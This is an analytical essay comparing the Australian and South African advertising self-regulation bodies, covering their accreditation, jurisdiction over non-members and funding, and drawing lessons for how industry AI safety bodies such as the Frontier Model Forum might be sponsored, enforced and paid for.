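The Australian Association of National Advertisers had helped fund the Council and, according to the Council's last chairman, had once strongly supported accreditation. By the 1990s it considered the scheme an unfair charge on its members. Koltai, who had sat on the Council as an industry member since 1984, set up a fighting fund with about ten large advertisers and briefed the Commission for its review. At the Tribunal the Association sided with the regulator and accused the Media Council and the agencies of running "cartels".

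The advertisers also disliked how the Council's chairman, Paul Toose, had handled a legal challenge to one of its decisions, and they doubted that the Council could judge complicated disputes between rivals about misleading claims.

Advertisers were hostile to the scheme because the Council mostly judged their claims, while accreditation rewarded media owners and agencies. Advertisers got nothing from accreditation and felt that they were paying for it. Rewarding the companies that had to refuse advertisements that the Council had ruled against was a sensible way to get rulings enforced, but it gave advertisers a reason to attack the arrangement that paid for the enforcement.

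### From the ruling to the closure

On 19 August 1996 the regulator, by then the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, announced a review of the codes' authorisation. It questioned whether the codes kept up with community needs, how well they worked as enforced rules, and whether the Council had enough public members. It also thought that people had lost confidence in the system and that changes to the Council's funding had eroded the original commitment to it.

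Without waiting for the outcome, the Media Council announced on 27 September, nine weeks after the Tribunal's ruling, that it would disband the codes at the end of the year. Toose said he had one hour's notice. The Council stopped taking complaints in October and closed in December.

The Council's staff had not expected this. Lianne Richards, then its executive assistant, recalled that the Council shared a floor and some board members with the Media Council and the accreditation office, but regarded itself as independent of both. It did decide cases independently, but it applied codes owned by the Media Council, and the promise to refuse advertisements came from media owners.

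The Commission had made the same mistake in 1995, when it saw no sign that complaints handling depended on accreditation. But its August review gave media owners a second reason to leave, since they would have had to defend the codes as well. It is impossible to know whether they would have kept the codes without the review. Revoking accreditation may still have been right, because advertisers were bearing the cost of an agreement that no longer did much for the public.

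For about fifteen months, Australians had no independent body to hear many of their complaints about advertisements. *Advertising*, part of an Australian Law Reform Commission inquiry, made this point about children and their carers in particular. Misleading advertisements were still illegal and the rules for children's television still applied, so the gap mattered most for advertisements that were lawful but offensive or irresponsible.

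### Two explanations of the collapse

In the Council's final report, Toose blamed its sponsors. He wrote that the Media Council had supported the codes only as long as its members "had the commercial benefits of accreditation". He also accused the advertisers of opposing adequate funding, wanting weaker codes, and seeking changes to the Council's charter that would have ended its independence. He had been complaining about funding since at least 1990.

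Critics blamed the Council for its own closure. Allan Fels, who chaired the Commission, said the Council had lost the support of every interest group, including consumers and advertisers. Koltai cited the bitterness of Toose's final report as the best explanation for the closure. The journalist Katrina Strickland wrote in October 1996 that 12 to 18 months of infighting had blocked every proposal for change. Abroad, The Media Leader attributed the closure to a lack of funding and disputes between advertising businesses and consumer groups.

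Toose's account explains the timing better. Consumer groups had fought the scheme since the mid-1980s and the Council had been short of money for years, but media owners kept the codes going until the month they permanently lost accreditation, then dropped them within weeks. Strickland also dates the start of the infighting to around the time of the accreditation review, so the dispute over accreditation probably caused some of it. The Advertising Standards Bureau, which Koltai founded, nevertheless discovered evidence in its own archives that the changes the advertisers wanted would have severely weakened the Council.

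The critics better explain why nobody stepped in. When the media owners left, the agencies or the advertisers could have taken over the Council and its codes, and a body with loyal supporters might have found such a sponsor in the three months before it closed. But by then the advertisers preferred to start again, and the consumer groups had their own plan for a replacement.

### What the 1998 successor changed

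Koltai had a plan ready. On 10 December 1996, the day before the Council's last meeting, advertisers, agencies, broadcasters, regulators and consumer groups met at Parliament House to discuss a new scheme. *Our story*, the AANA's own timeline, dates the advertisers' takeover to 1996, although the new Advertising Standards Board did not take complaints until January 1998.

Advertisers replaced media owners in writing the code and organising the scheme, which was funded by a levy on advertising that agencies collected. A separate panel, the Advertising Claims Board, handled disputes between rivals, while the main Board concentrated on complaints from the public. The main Board's twelve original members included the novelist Thomas Keneally and the cricketer Geoff Lawson, and none represented the industry. It had no permanent chair because Koltai did not want one person to dominate.

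Consumer organisations had no seats either. Koltai told the minister that including them "would strongly diminish industry support", which would be fatal. The Australian Consumers' Association called the Board an elitist media group and objected that the system was hard to enforce. Koltai later admitted that the first code was "fairly kind". The government accepted the plan, though the Commission noted that the plan was not its ideal model of self-regulation.

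How much the new Board differed from the old Council is debatable. Crawford considers the Board more representative of the community and credits it with a website that published every case report. But *Upholding whose values?* (Crawford and Spence-Stone, 2012) compares the annual reports, decisions and press coverage of both bodies and finds the two fundamentally similar. It raises serious doubts about whether either put the public's interests ahead of the industry's.

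The biggest change was in the reason for supporting the system. The earlier comparison of *c*, the cost of private rules, with *L*, the cost of a law, leaves out *b*, the benefits that a company gets only while it supports the body. If its departure would raise the chance of a law by *d*, the company stays as long as

*c* < *b* + (*d* × *L*)

For media owners, *b* was accreditation. Their *L* was fairly small because a law on advertising would fall mainly on advertisers, although the bans on cigarette advertising had shown that media owners could lose revenue too. Once the Tribunal removed *b*, they had little reason to pay *c*. Advertisers had never received much *b*, but their *L* was large. Koltai's campaign for the new levy told advertisers bluntly that they would have only themselves to blame if the government ended up regulating advertising.

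The new system therefore had no private privilege like accreditation for a regulator to strike down. Ad Standards' *What is self-regulation?* explains that media owners still help to remove advertisements that break the rules, but they no longer get a special agreement in return. The system again relies heavily on one sponsor. ACCM's *Does advertising content meet community standards*, an editorial from a children's media charity, notes that the advertisers' association and the complaints body are merging to cut cost and complexity. If advertisers stop fearing a law, no other group has an obvious reason to take over.

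### What an AI company would lose by leaving

A company that left the Frontier Model Forum today would lose its place in the scheme for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, its say in the working groups, and some standing with governments. These benefits are worth having, but the Forum publishes its briefs and technical reports, so a former member could keep reading them and still exchange warnings directly with other companies or the government.

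In a hypothetical example, membership costs a developer $5 million a year, mostly in staff time. Leaving would raise the chance of a law by one percentage point, and the law would cost the developer $100 million a year. The political risk of leaving is therefore $1 million a year, so the developer stays only if the benefits reserved for members are worth more than $4 million a year. The Forum's members can afford the $5 million, and probably stay partly out of habit and conviction. But a body that started to rule against its members would raise the cost of membership, *c*, and the benefits reserved for members, *b*, would have to rise to keep them.

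The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could offer a much larger benefit if hospitals, banks and government agencies bought only from developers whose models had passed an accredited audit. A developer that left would then lose many of its customers. Of the possible AI arrangements, this would most resemble Australian accreditation, because established companies would write the terms on which others could trade. Small developers and makers of open models, like the Australian advertisers, would pay for a system that mainly rewarded others. One of them would eventually take its case to a competition regulator, as Koltai did.

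An AI safety body would be in a stronger position than the Media Council if the commercial benefit it offered came directly from its safety work. Buyers want an audit certificate because of the tests behind it, so a regulator couldn't end the certificate without affecting the tests. The Media Council's credit and commission arrangements had nothing to do with whether an advertisement's claims were true. If an AI safety body also arranged cheaper computing power or common prices for its members, a regulator could remove that part alone. Companies that had joined for the cheap computing might then leave, and the testing would lose their support even though no one had objected to it.

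Six companies promised in September to hire external auditors whether or not an industry authority exists. If they keep that promise, a regulator using the Australian test, which compares the future with and without the authority, could conclude that most of the testing would happen anyway. It could then give the authority little credit for the testing, as the Tribunal did with the taxi networks. The authority would have to show what it added, such as common standards or auditors that the companies had not picked for themselves.

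Legislators could supply the benefit instead, as the Californian bill on liability protection would. Competition regulators would have less to object to, because the advantage would come from the state and not from an agreement among companies to withhold something. But a later legislature could repeal it, and companies would then have to decide, as Australian media owners did in 1996, whether the body was still worth supporting.

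Whoever withdraws such a benefit can soften the effect by waiting until another sponsor has taken over the standards and the staff. In Australia, the decision to abandon the codes came nine weeks after the loss of accreditation, and replacing them took more than a year. In the meantime, advertisers still had to obey a law against misleading the public. AI developers in most American states would have no comparable law. A closing AI safety body would probably also hold confidential incident reports and test results that someone else would have to look after.

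## How South Africa's advertising body lost its power over non-members

Australia's media owners ended their advertising council by withdrawing from it. South Africa's media owners stayed with their advertising body, but companies that had never joined challenged its power over them.

The Advertising Standards Authority of South Africa was a private company, and its code was a contract among its members. As the Supreme Court of Appeal explained in *The Advertising Standards Authority v Herbex (Pty) Ltd* (2017), the code also affected non-members, because the members who sold advertising space had promised not to accept advertisements that broke it. If a non-member ignored reasonable requests, the Authority sent its members an Ad-Alert and they refused its advertisements.

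Judges have given different accounts of how much an alert covers. In 2017 the appeal court wrote that members would publish no advertisements from the offending company. In 2022 the same court described members refusing only the offending advertisement. Under the 2017 account, a company with many products could lose all its advertising in members' media because of one campaign.

The Authority also had statutory support in television and radio. The Electronic Communications Act of 2005 requires every licensed broadcaster to follow the advertising code, whether or not it is a member. A committee of the state communications regulator hears complaints about non-member broadcasters, and the regulator can penalise any broadcaster that breaks the code. As in Britain, the duty falls on the broadcaster, not the advertiser.

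### What Herbex won

Herbex sold complementary medicines. It wasn't a member, but for many years it defended itself against complaints and paid to appeal against rulings. Then it took legal advice and sued.

The advertiser argued that the Authority, as a private company, could not judge it without its agreement, and that the Authority's standard letter had misled it into taking part. It also said that the published rulings had damaged its business and that the process violated its constitutional rights to free expression and trade.

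The Authority accepted that its code applied only to members and that outsiders could lawfully ignore its rulings, but it denied that its letters were misleading or that it had posed as a state body. It said a ruling could affect Herbex only if Herbex wanted to advertise with a member, which on the evidence Herbex had never tried to do.

The High Court in Johannesburg ruled for Herbex in 2016. *The Jurisdiction of the Advertising Regulatory Board over Non-members* (Visagie, 2023) sets out the reasoning. Members of an association can't agree among themselves to bind an outsider to their contract. By treating outsiders' advertisements exactly like members', the Authority was in effect making Herbex a member against its will, which violated the company's constitutional right not to associate.

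Acting Judge Du Plessis declared all the rulings against Herbex void. The Authority had to take them off its website, stop judging the company without its consent, and repay R169,518 in appeal fees with interest. It also had to tell other non-members that they did not have to take part.

The most damaging part was a general declaration that the Authority had no jurisdiction over any non-member. The Authority feared that this would stop it from even considering a non-member's advertisement in a member's newspaper or on a licensed radio station. It also wanted to assess advertisements that had appeared only in non-members' media, so that its members would know what to do if the advertisers approached them later.

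The appeal court never had to rule on these points after a full argument. At the hearing in August 2017 the judges saw that the two sides were close, and adjourned so that they could settle. On 29 September the court made the settlement its order:

- The Authority has no jurisdiction over a non-member. Unless the company consents, the Authority can't require it to take part in a case, issue an order against it or penalise it.
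- The Authority may consider any advertisement, whoever publishes it, and tell its own members whether to accept or withdraw it. The non-member has no duty to obey.

The Authority had to include both points in its standard letter. The orders about old rulings and fees lapsed, so it did not have to repay Herbex or delete anything.

The Authority gave up very little formal power, since it had already conceded that non-members could ignore it, but it could no longer benefit from their uncertainty about whether they had to respond. Herbex had answered complaints for years before lawyers told it that it didn't have to, and other companies had probably done the same. After 2017, the Authority told non-members in its own letter that they didn't have to respond.

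### Two brands of soap

The Authority became insolvent in 2018, and its successor, the Advertising Regulatory Board, copied the 2017 order almost word for word into its founding document. The Board has more than 335 direct and indirect members through a handful of trade associations.

In December 2019 one of them, Colgate-Palmolive, complained that the packaging of Securex soap imitated its own. Bliss Brands, which makes Securex, was not a member. The Board wrote to Bliss that it need not respond, and invited it to say if it did not consider itself bound. Bliss defended the packaging in full without objecting to the Board's authority, and asked for six months to change it if it lost.

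The Board's staff dismissed the complaint, but an appeals committee upheld it. The final committee split evenly in August 2020, and its chair, a retired judge, cast the deciding vote for Colgate. The committee found that Securex had taken "a spade full of inspiration" from Colgate's design, according to a passage quoted in the High Court of South Africa's *Bliss Brands (Pty) Ltd v Colgate-Palmolive (Pty) Ltd* (2025).

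Bliss asked the High Court to set the ruling aside, still without questioning the Board's jurisdiction. Judge Fisher raised the question unprompted and invited both sides to argue it. In May 2021 Fisher ruled that the Board could not issue any ruling about a non-member's advertising, even as guidance for its own members.

Fisher reasoned that the first half of the 2017 order applied to everyone, while the second half was a private settlement between Herbex and the old Authority. An Ad-Alert had "all the features of an indirect boycott", because the Board's members made up all of South Africa's print, digital and broadcast media. Fisher also thought that the Board could look biased when a member that helped fund it complained about a non-member.

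The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned this in April 2022, in *Advertising Regulatory Board NPC and Others v Bliss Brands (Pty) Ltd*. The judges found that Bliss had consented by taking part at every stage. They could have stopped there, but the Board's lawyers asked them to rule on the Board's powers too, which Fisher's ruling would otherwise have left in doubt.

The judges held that both halves of the 2017 order applied to every non-member, since a settlement that a court adopts is as binding as any other order. They also held that the Board's member publishers could refuse advertisements under their freedom of expression, and that letting a shared panel decide for them was an exercise of their freedom of association. Bliss was equally free not to join, but that gave it no right to tell members whose advertisements to carry.

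On the boycott, the judges found no evidence that the Board's members controlled all the media. Bliss could still advertise on its own website, on Facebook or Instagram, or with any publisher outside the Board. The judges also found no bias, because only 38 of the members were funders, one funder's representative sat on each appeal committee, and the Board did not tell committee members whether a party was a funder.

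The judges also objected that Bliss had raised the claim about total media coverage too late, so no court has decided whether an alert that actually shut a company out of all media would be lawful.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Bliss appealed again, but in June 2023 the Constitutional Court unanimously refused to hear the appeal. According to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2023), it refused because Bliss had consented to the Board's jurisdiction. The judges recognised that the dispute raised wider constitutional questions, but deliberately did not decide them because Bliss's consent settled the case.

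Bliss had argued that a non-member can never truly consent, since the Board will judge the advertisement anyway and can send out an alert. Justice Madlanga replied that some non-members may well choose to take part, so whether a particular company consented is a question of fact. According to paragraph 18 of the judgment, quoted in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Bliss Brands (Pty) Ltd v Colgate-Palmolive (Pty) Ltd and Others* (2026), if a non-member does not submit, the Board's members may not carry the advertisement, but the company can keep advertising elsewhere and keep using its packaging. If it does submit, "the ARB can make directions which are binding on the non-member".

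That passage describes how an alert works. The court did not decide whether the constitution allows one against a company that has refused to take part. The 2022 judgment does support alerts against unwilling outsiders, and lower courts have to follow it, but the company in that case had been willing to take part. *The Advertising Regulatory Board's Jurisdiction* (Radu, Mahomedy and Mafuyeka, 2025) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the litigation decisively affirms the Board's authority.

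### The price of answering the letter

Bliss's consent led to three court rulings against it. In February 2024 the High Court upheld the Board's ruling and gave Bliss three months to comply. Bliss changed the shade of blue on its packaging, moved some images and added stripes. In October a judge held it in contempt because the new packaging was hard to tell from the old. Bliss revised the packaging again, and in December another judge found that the newer version was still in breach.

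The December order covered only media belonging to the Board's members, on the ground that the Board had no jurisdiction over anyone else. Colgate appealed against that limit, and on 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal removed it. Because Bliss had submitted to the Board, it had to withdraw both versions of the packaging from every medium in which they appeared, a much heavier duty than a company that had ignored the Board's letter would have faced.

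The choice facing a non-member can be put in the terms used earlier, where *W* is the cost of withdrawing an advertisement, *V* the value of the campaign and *s* the share of the audience that members control. If the company stays silent and loses, members refuse the advertisement, which costs it *s* × *V*. If it takes part and loses, it has to withdraw the advertisement everywhere, which costs *W*. Let *u* be the chance of losing in silence and *t* the smaller chance of losing after putting up a defence. When media refusal is the cheaper of the two penalties, taking part makes sense only if

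*t* × *W* < *u* × *s* × *V*

Suppose withdrawal costs £2 million, the campaign is worth £10 million, and a defence cuts the chance of losing from 80% to 40%. Defending the case then has an expected cost of £800,000. If members control 15% of the audience, ignoring the letter has an expected cost of £1.2 million, so the company should defend itself. If they control 5%, the expected cost falls to £400,000 and the company should ignore the letter. Packaging reaches most buyers on a shop shelf, so that share was probably close to zero for Bliss.

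The rule therefore favours companies that refuse to engage, which is awkward for a body that depends on cooperation. A company might be able to defend its advertisement without accepting the Board's jurisdiction if it objected to that jurisdiction first. The judges relied heavily on Bliss never having objected, but they did not have to decide what would have happened if it had.

Many non-members still cooperate. Visagie describes a 2019 complaint about FAW, a non-member truck maker, for advertising a price without value-added tax. FAW corrected the advertisement at once, and the Board closed the case without a ruling. A small correction is less trouble than a dispute, and the Board publishes its decisions, so a non-member that loses can still get bad press.

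When the fast-food chain Steers complained about an advertisement by Burger King, another non-member, the Board upheld the complaint and advised its members not to accept the advertisement in its current form, but it did not order Burger King to do anything.

### Why a leaky sanction is easier to defend

South African law distinguishes between ordering a non-member to stop running an advertisement and instructing every newspaper to refuse it, because the body's members are free to choose what they publish and the non-member can advertise elsewhere. To the non-member, the two may feel much the same.

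The larger *s* is, the more likely a company is to obey an industry body. But as *s* approaches 100%, it becomes harder to say that the company still has a choice, and Fisher's description of a boycott becomes more convincing. The 2022 judgment was easier to write because the Board's members did not control Facebook.

A body with more complete control can still be lawful if outsiders get a fair hearing and a court can review its decisions. The appeal judges cited a 1987 English case about the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body whose code had no legal force. A company that ignored the Panel risked losing access to the securities markets, so the English judges accepted that they could review its decisions. South African courts can review the Board's decisions in a similar way.

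The gaps in the Board's jurisdiction harm the public. Radu and colleagues, who study the marketing of unhealthy food, consider jurisdiction critical to protecting children. A snack company that dislikes a rule can stay outside the Board and advertise on its own social media accounts, where many children are likely to see the ads.

### The same four grounds in AI

In 2022 the appeal judges listed four grounds on which the Board can consider an advertisement. Each has a possible counterpart for AI models:

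| Why the Board may consider an advertisement | Possible counterpart for an AI safety body |
|---|---|
| The advertiser is a member | The developer is a member |
| The publisher is a member | The cloud provider or app store that carries the model is a member |
| Neither is a member, but members want guidance | Members want to know whether to host or buy an outsider's model |
| A statute makes broadcasters follow the code | A statute makes banks or hospitals use only models that meet the body's standard |

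Guidance to members would be the easiest of the four to start with, since it needs neither the developer's agreement nor a new law.

It would suit open-weight models particularly well, because anyone can download the weights and test them even if the developer doesn't respond.

### AI companies that stay outside

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed both the Seoul commitments and the September accord, but it was not among the companies reported to be founding the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Mark Zuckerberg objected in the summer to a regulator with government backing, which the planned authority would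 not have.

李 attributes Meta's expected absence from the first round of assessments to the unsettled definition of a "frontier model", so the absence doesn't amount to a refusal. Even if a later Meta model meets that definition, a benchmark result alone can't make a voluntary authority's standards apply to Meta. The authority could test Meta's model and advise its members about it, but it would need Meta's consent or a law to order Meta to change the model.

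The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act when they offer general-purpose models in Europe, and a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies.

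Unlike Bliss, Meta can't avoid the main duties by refusing the code, which only changes how it proves compliance. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it gives an American industry body no authority.

Chinese developers of open-weight models are even harder to reach. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by 2025. A Chinese company has little reason to submit to a private American body, and might reasonably suspect that accepting an invitation to discuss its test results would later count as consent to that body's authority.

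Bliss complained about a panel linked to its rival, and the Board could answer that funders made up about one in nine of its members and that independent lawyers chaired the appeal committees. The planned authority would start with three founding companies that compete directly with the outsiders it would assess. An outsider would have much better grounds for complaint than Bliss had, unless people with no stake in those companies made the decisions.

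### What members could refuse to do for an outsider

Cloud companies have the role closest to a newspaper's, and one could drop an outsider's model from its catalogue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer customers ready-to-use models from other developers, including Chinese open-weight ones. Each can generally choose which models to offer, as long as it honours its existing contracts. A safety body could publish its test results for an outsider's model and let each company decide how to respond.

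If the cloud company dropped the model, customers could still use it, less conveniently, by downloading the weights and running them on rented servers. To prevent that, the company would have to forbid the model in its terms of service and find out what its customers were running, which many of them would regard as spying.

Members could also decline to buy or build on the model and require their suppliers to do the same. A body could withhold its certificate from a model that failed a test or from a developer that refused to supply the necessary records.

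A refusal by chip makers to supply an outsider could do the most damage and would be the hardest to defend. A developer refused by the main supplier can't easily buy chips elsewhere, so the refusal would look much more like the total exclusion that Fisher described. It would also punish the whole company for one model. A refusal that covers a single model, gives the reason, and ends when the developer fixes the problem is closer to what the South African judges accepted.

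The judges' reasoning does not fully apply to companies that rent out servers. The judges relied on a publisher's right not to print something, and cited American cases protecting newspapers and companies from having to carry other people's messages. Renting out servers is less obviously a way of expressing an opinion, so a server company would have to rely more on its ordinary freedom to choose its customers. That freedom is narrower when rivals agree in advance to refuse the same company, which American law may treat as an illegal group boycott.

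Some refusals would be lawful but foolish. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's members could withhold warnings about vulnerabilities from developers that do not join. A developer that was not warned of a dangerous flaw in its model would leave it unfixed, and attackers could exploit it to harm people with no connection to the Forum.

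## How advertising and AI bodies are paid for

When South Africa's appeal court settled the Herbex case in September 2017, the country's Advertising Standards Authority was already deep in debt and had laid off 14 people. A year later it went into liquidation. Its money troubles had begun long before the court case, when media owners disagreed about how to collect its income.

### Three ways to raise the money

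With a levy, the body's income grows with the market and the biggest spenders pay most. Membership fees are easier to collect, but every member knows what it pays and can ask each year whether the body is worth the money. Companies that use the body pay the charges for handling cases. These charges discourage frivolous complaints between rivals, but also some valid ones, and the income from them varies with the number of disputes.

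Many advertising bodies combine these methods. New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority lists member subscriptions and advertiser levies as sources of funding in *Self-regulation and the Industry Levy*. The National Advertising Division in the United States charges companies that challenge a rival's claims. South Africa's present body, the Advertising Regulatory Board, asks for voluntary contributions and gives contributors a discount on cases. Consumers complain for free, but according to the Board's *If you have a complaint*, a contributor pays R10,000 before tax to file a complaint against a competitor in 2026, and a non-contributor pays R27,000.

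The discount gives some companies a reason to contribute. When the Board opened in 2018, it asked for contributions of at least R1,000 a month, or R12,000 a year. If that minimum still applies, a company that contributes the minimum and files one complaint a year saves R17,000, which is R5,000 more than it contributes. A company that never complains about its rivals gets nothing from the discount, so it needs another reason to contribute.

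### How the British and Australian levies work

When a British advertiser spends £1,000 on posters through a media agency, a firm that plans and buys advertising space, the invoice normally includes a 0.1% levy of £1. The agency adds the levy automatically and passes it on every quarter to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof). A sister company, Basbof, receives the levy on television and radio advertising. Royal Mail collects 0.2% on bulk advertising mail.

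Advertisers have to follow the advertising code, but paying the levy is voluntary. Most large advertisers probably pay because the sum is so small, someone else has already added it to the bill, and they would have to actively refuse.

Asbof separates the advertisers from the people who judge them. The ASA's *Our funding* explains that neither the Authority nor the two collecting companies know which advertisers pay. A Council member therefore can't go easy on a shampoo company because it contributes, or punish one that doesn't. The company also has little leverage over the Authority. If it spends £20 million a year through agencies, its levy is £20,000, less than 0.2% of the Authority's income.

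Secrecy also protects advertisers from one another. Anyone who learns that a company paid a levy of £20,000 at a rate of 0.1% can work out its advertising budget, which would be useful to its competitors. When Robert Koltai rebuilt the Australian system in 1997, agencies agreed to collect a levy and send it each quarter to an independent company, which would fund the complaints body. The Advertising Standards Bureau says this company was kept separate from the agencies, the advertisers' association and the complaints body to keep advertising billings confidential.

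The Australian levy began at 0.035%, or $350 for every $1 million spent. It rose in 2014, and AANA's *The Media Levy* gives the current rate as 0.05%.

| Levy | Rate | Paid on each million spent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, advertising space | 0.1% | £1,000 |
| Britain, bulk mail | 0.2% | £2,000 |
| Australia, at the start | 0.035% | $350 |
| Australia, now | 0.05% | $500 |
| South Africa, old levy, shared with a research foundation | 1% | R10,000 |
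| South Africa, voluntary levy of 2017 | 0.1% | R1,000 |

In Australia, however, the sponsors are close to the complaints body, Ad Standards, because it shares a board of directors with the advertisers' association. Ad Standards says the board's work is entirely separate from that of the panels that decide cases.

### Advertising that bypasses the agencies

Agencies can collect a levy only on the advertising they buy, so they collect nothing from a plumber who buys search advertisements directly from Google.

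A large part of British advertising spending now brings in no levy. Advertisers spent £46.7 billion in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *UK ad spend records £46.7bn media investment in 2025* (2026), so a levy of 0.1% on all of it would have raised £46.7 million. ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) shows that the two collecting companies provided £11.1 million, or about 24p for every £1,000 spent instead of £1. The levy itself raised less than that, because the £11.1 million includes sums that online platforms such as Meta and TikTok pay to Asbof directly.

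The Authority isn't in immediate financial trouble. Its total income rose 11% in 2025 to £12.6 million, and it lost only £76,000. But about 60% of the increase came from outside the levy. Google and other platforms contributed just over £1 million through the European Advertising Standards Alliance, an association of national bodies.

In 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to find a new funding model. ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* reports that Google and Meta are providing extra money in the meantime. Stephen Woodford, head of the Advertising Association, wants a model that is linked to inflation and will last ten years. In *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry*, he says there is a shortfall because the levy depends on agencies and small advertisers increasingly buy ads themselves.

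The platforms' contributions are a sensible stopgap, but they weaken the protection that Asbof was meant to provide, because everybody at the Authority knows that Google and Meta pay. More About Advertising's *Poachers turn gamekeepers?* points out that many people blame the same two companies for polluting the internet. The Authority also depends on them to take down advertisements and open their archives. It would be safer if the platforms added the levy to their customers' bills, because the money would then come from a great many advertisers and the platforms would only collect it. Asbof is trying to persuade them to do this. Google has offered it to some search advertisers since 2016, but only if they opt in.

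Australia has the same problem. Mediaweek's *AANA announces that Facebook has agreed to fund advertising self-regulation* (2021) quotes the advertisers' association as saying that ads bought directly were bypassing the levy while the growth of online advertising gave the complaints body more work. Facebook began paying into the system directly in 2021.

### How the South African authority ran out of money

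South Africa's old levy was much higher, at 1% of media billings. Media owners collected it and paid it to a central agency, Mamca, which divided it between the advertising body and a foundation that did research for the industry, according to Bizcommunity.

Print publishers left this arrangement around 2006. Their association collected from its own members and made one monthly payment without disclosing what each publisher had contributed. *Has the ASA 'lost the plot'?* (Nevill, 2012) reports that the outdoor advertising association later withdrew from Mamca too, and that the broadcasters then felt they had no choice but to follow.

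British payers are anonymous too, but each agency adds the same percentage to every bill. In South Africa the rate itself was secret, so broadcasters couldn't tell whether publishers were paying their share. The Marketing Association of South Africa, which represents advertisers, asked for a visible levy on the price of advertising and a role in managing the fund.

Some media owners also thought the Authority cost too much. Mike Robertson of the newspaper group Avusa complained of requests for increases far above inflation. Paul Jenkins, chairman of the publisher Caxton, described a case that had taken over a year, plus four months on appeal. Thembi Msibi, the Authority's chief executive, told The Media Online that there was no funding crisis.

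By February 2015 Msibi had changed position. Msibi and the chairman, Nkwenkwe Nkomo, wrote to the agencies' association that the Authority couldn't do its job on the money it was getting. The Authority was close to shutting down at the time.

On 18 October 2016 the board put the Authority into business rescue, a procedure in which an outside practitioner supervises a struggling company while it reorganises. The board said it needed time to restructure and rebuild its funding model (MyPressportal, *Advertising Standards Authority of South Africa placed into Business Rescue*, 2016). Nkomo also hoped that the government would recognise the Authority as an ombudsman under consumer law, which would have strengthened its jurisdiction.

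Members accepted a rescue plan in April 2017. The Authority got a new board, gave up 60% of its offices and laid off the 14 staff, including the two with the highest pay. Gail Schimmel, an advertising lawyer, became acting chief executive in June. She had to find just over R5 million for old debts and about R6 million for the next year's costs (Nevill, 2017, *ASA undergoes radical restructuring, ready for business*). By August supporters had provided almost R4.5 million.

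Much of this money came from companies that paid filing fees in advance, as credit towards future complaints. These payments kept the Authority open but would reduce its income from later cases. Some marketers feared losing their money if the Authority closed anyway, so Schimmel let larger contributors pay in monthly instalments.

In November 2017 the Authority launched a voluntary levy of 0.1% of advertising spending, which media buying agencies would collect from marketers. Agencies placed about R15 billion of advertising a year, so if half of it carried the levy, the Authority would receive R7.5 million, enough for its running costs, according to Afro-IP's *South Africa's ASA launches funding model* (2017). British advertisers are charged their levy unless they object, whereas South African marketers had to choose to pay, at a time when the Authority might not survive the year.

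Within weeks Schimmel was reconsidering. KISCH IP's *Has The Advertising Standards Authority Regained Its Authority* (2017) explains that many marketers seemed to prefer a flat monthly fee. A flat fee is easier to budget for, but it doesn't grow with advertising spending, so a very large advertiser may pay no more than a small one.

The Authority had cut its costs and turnaround times and had some regular income again, but it still had its old debts. Bizcommunity's *Eripio issues Notice of Liquidation to ASA* reported that in early October 2018 the South African Revenue Service, the main creditor, unexpectedly rejected the Authority's offer to its creditors, and the rescue practitioners put the company into liquidation.

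The Advertising Regulatory Board opened a month later, on 5 November, with Schimmel in charge and the same code, but without the debts. It had three staff and paid former employees to decide cases as contractors. *Out with the old ASA and in with the new ARB* (Nevill, 2018) reports that funding would be voluntary. The Board asked marketers to consider giving 0.1% of their advertising spending, and asked both marketers and agencies to give at least R1,000 a month.

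The Board has lasted eight years on this basis, but few companies pay. In its fifth-anniversary statement, published in Bizcommunity's *ARB celebrates 5 years of successful operation and growth*, the Board acknowledged that a "comparatively small number of funders" carried the burden for the whole industry.

### How much the court case contributed

Money was the main cause of the Authority's failure. The funding dispute was public by 2011, and the Authority nearly closed in February 2015, more than a year before Herbex won in the High Court. In the Authority's own explanation, which Nevill quotes, it lost the levy, its managers and board reacted too slowly, and years of stopgaps and financial mismanagement followed, "aggravated by litigation".

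The High Court's order to repay Herbex lapsed on appeal, and the sum was only about 3% of the old debts. Legal fees must have been higher than that. A separate damages claim by the Medical Nutritional Institute was still pending when the Authority was asking companies for money, and KISCH IP thought much depended on the outcome. A marketer might reasonably hesitate to donate money that the Authority could have to pay out in damages.

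The High Court ruling also came five months before business rescue, when the Authority needed to persuade companies that its decisions mattered, and it could have discouraged some of them. But the 2017 settlement restored most of the Authority's practical powers, and its finances still failed. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Advertising Standards Authority Back On Track* (2017) said the Authority's jurisdiction was no longer in question and predicted that it would turn its full attention to money. After the liquidation, Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *The Code of Advertising Practice is once again safe* listed the old funding model among the reasons for it. None of these accounts gives a figure for the litigation, so exactly how much it contributed to the failure is unknown.

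### What pays for the AI bodies

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees. Because it is a non-profit trade association, the public can see its total income in its annual tax return, but the return need not show what each company paid. The Forum has so few members that they and the staff probably know roughly how much each company pays.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund is separate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, part of which came from philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Fund gives grants to outside researchers, for example to develop better tests of dangerous capabilities. At first the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, administered the grants, which kept the companies at some distance from the researchers. But a fund of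 this kind is designed to pay for research projects rather than a permanent staff of judges, and it can stop when the money runs out.

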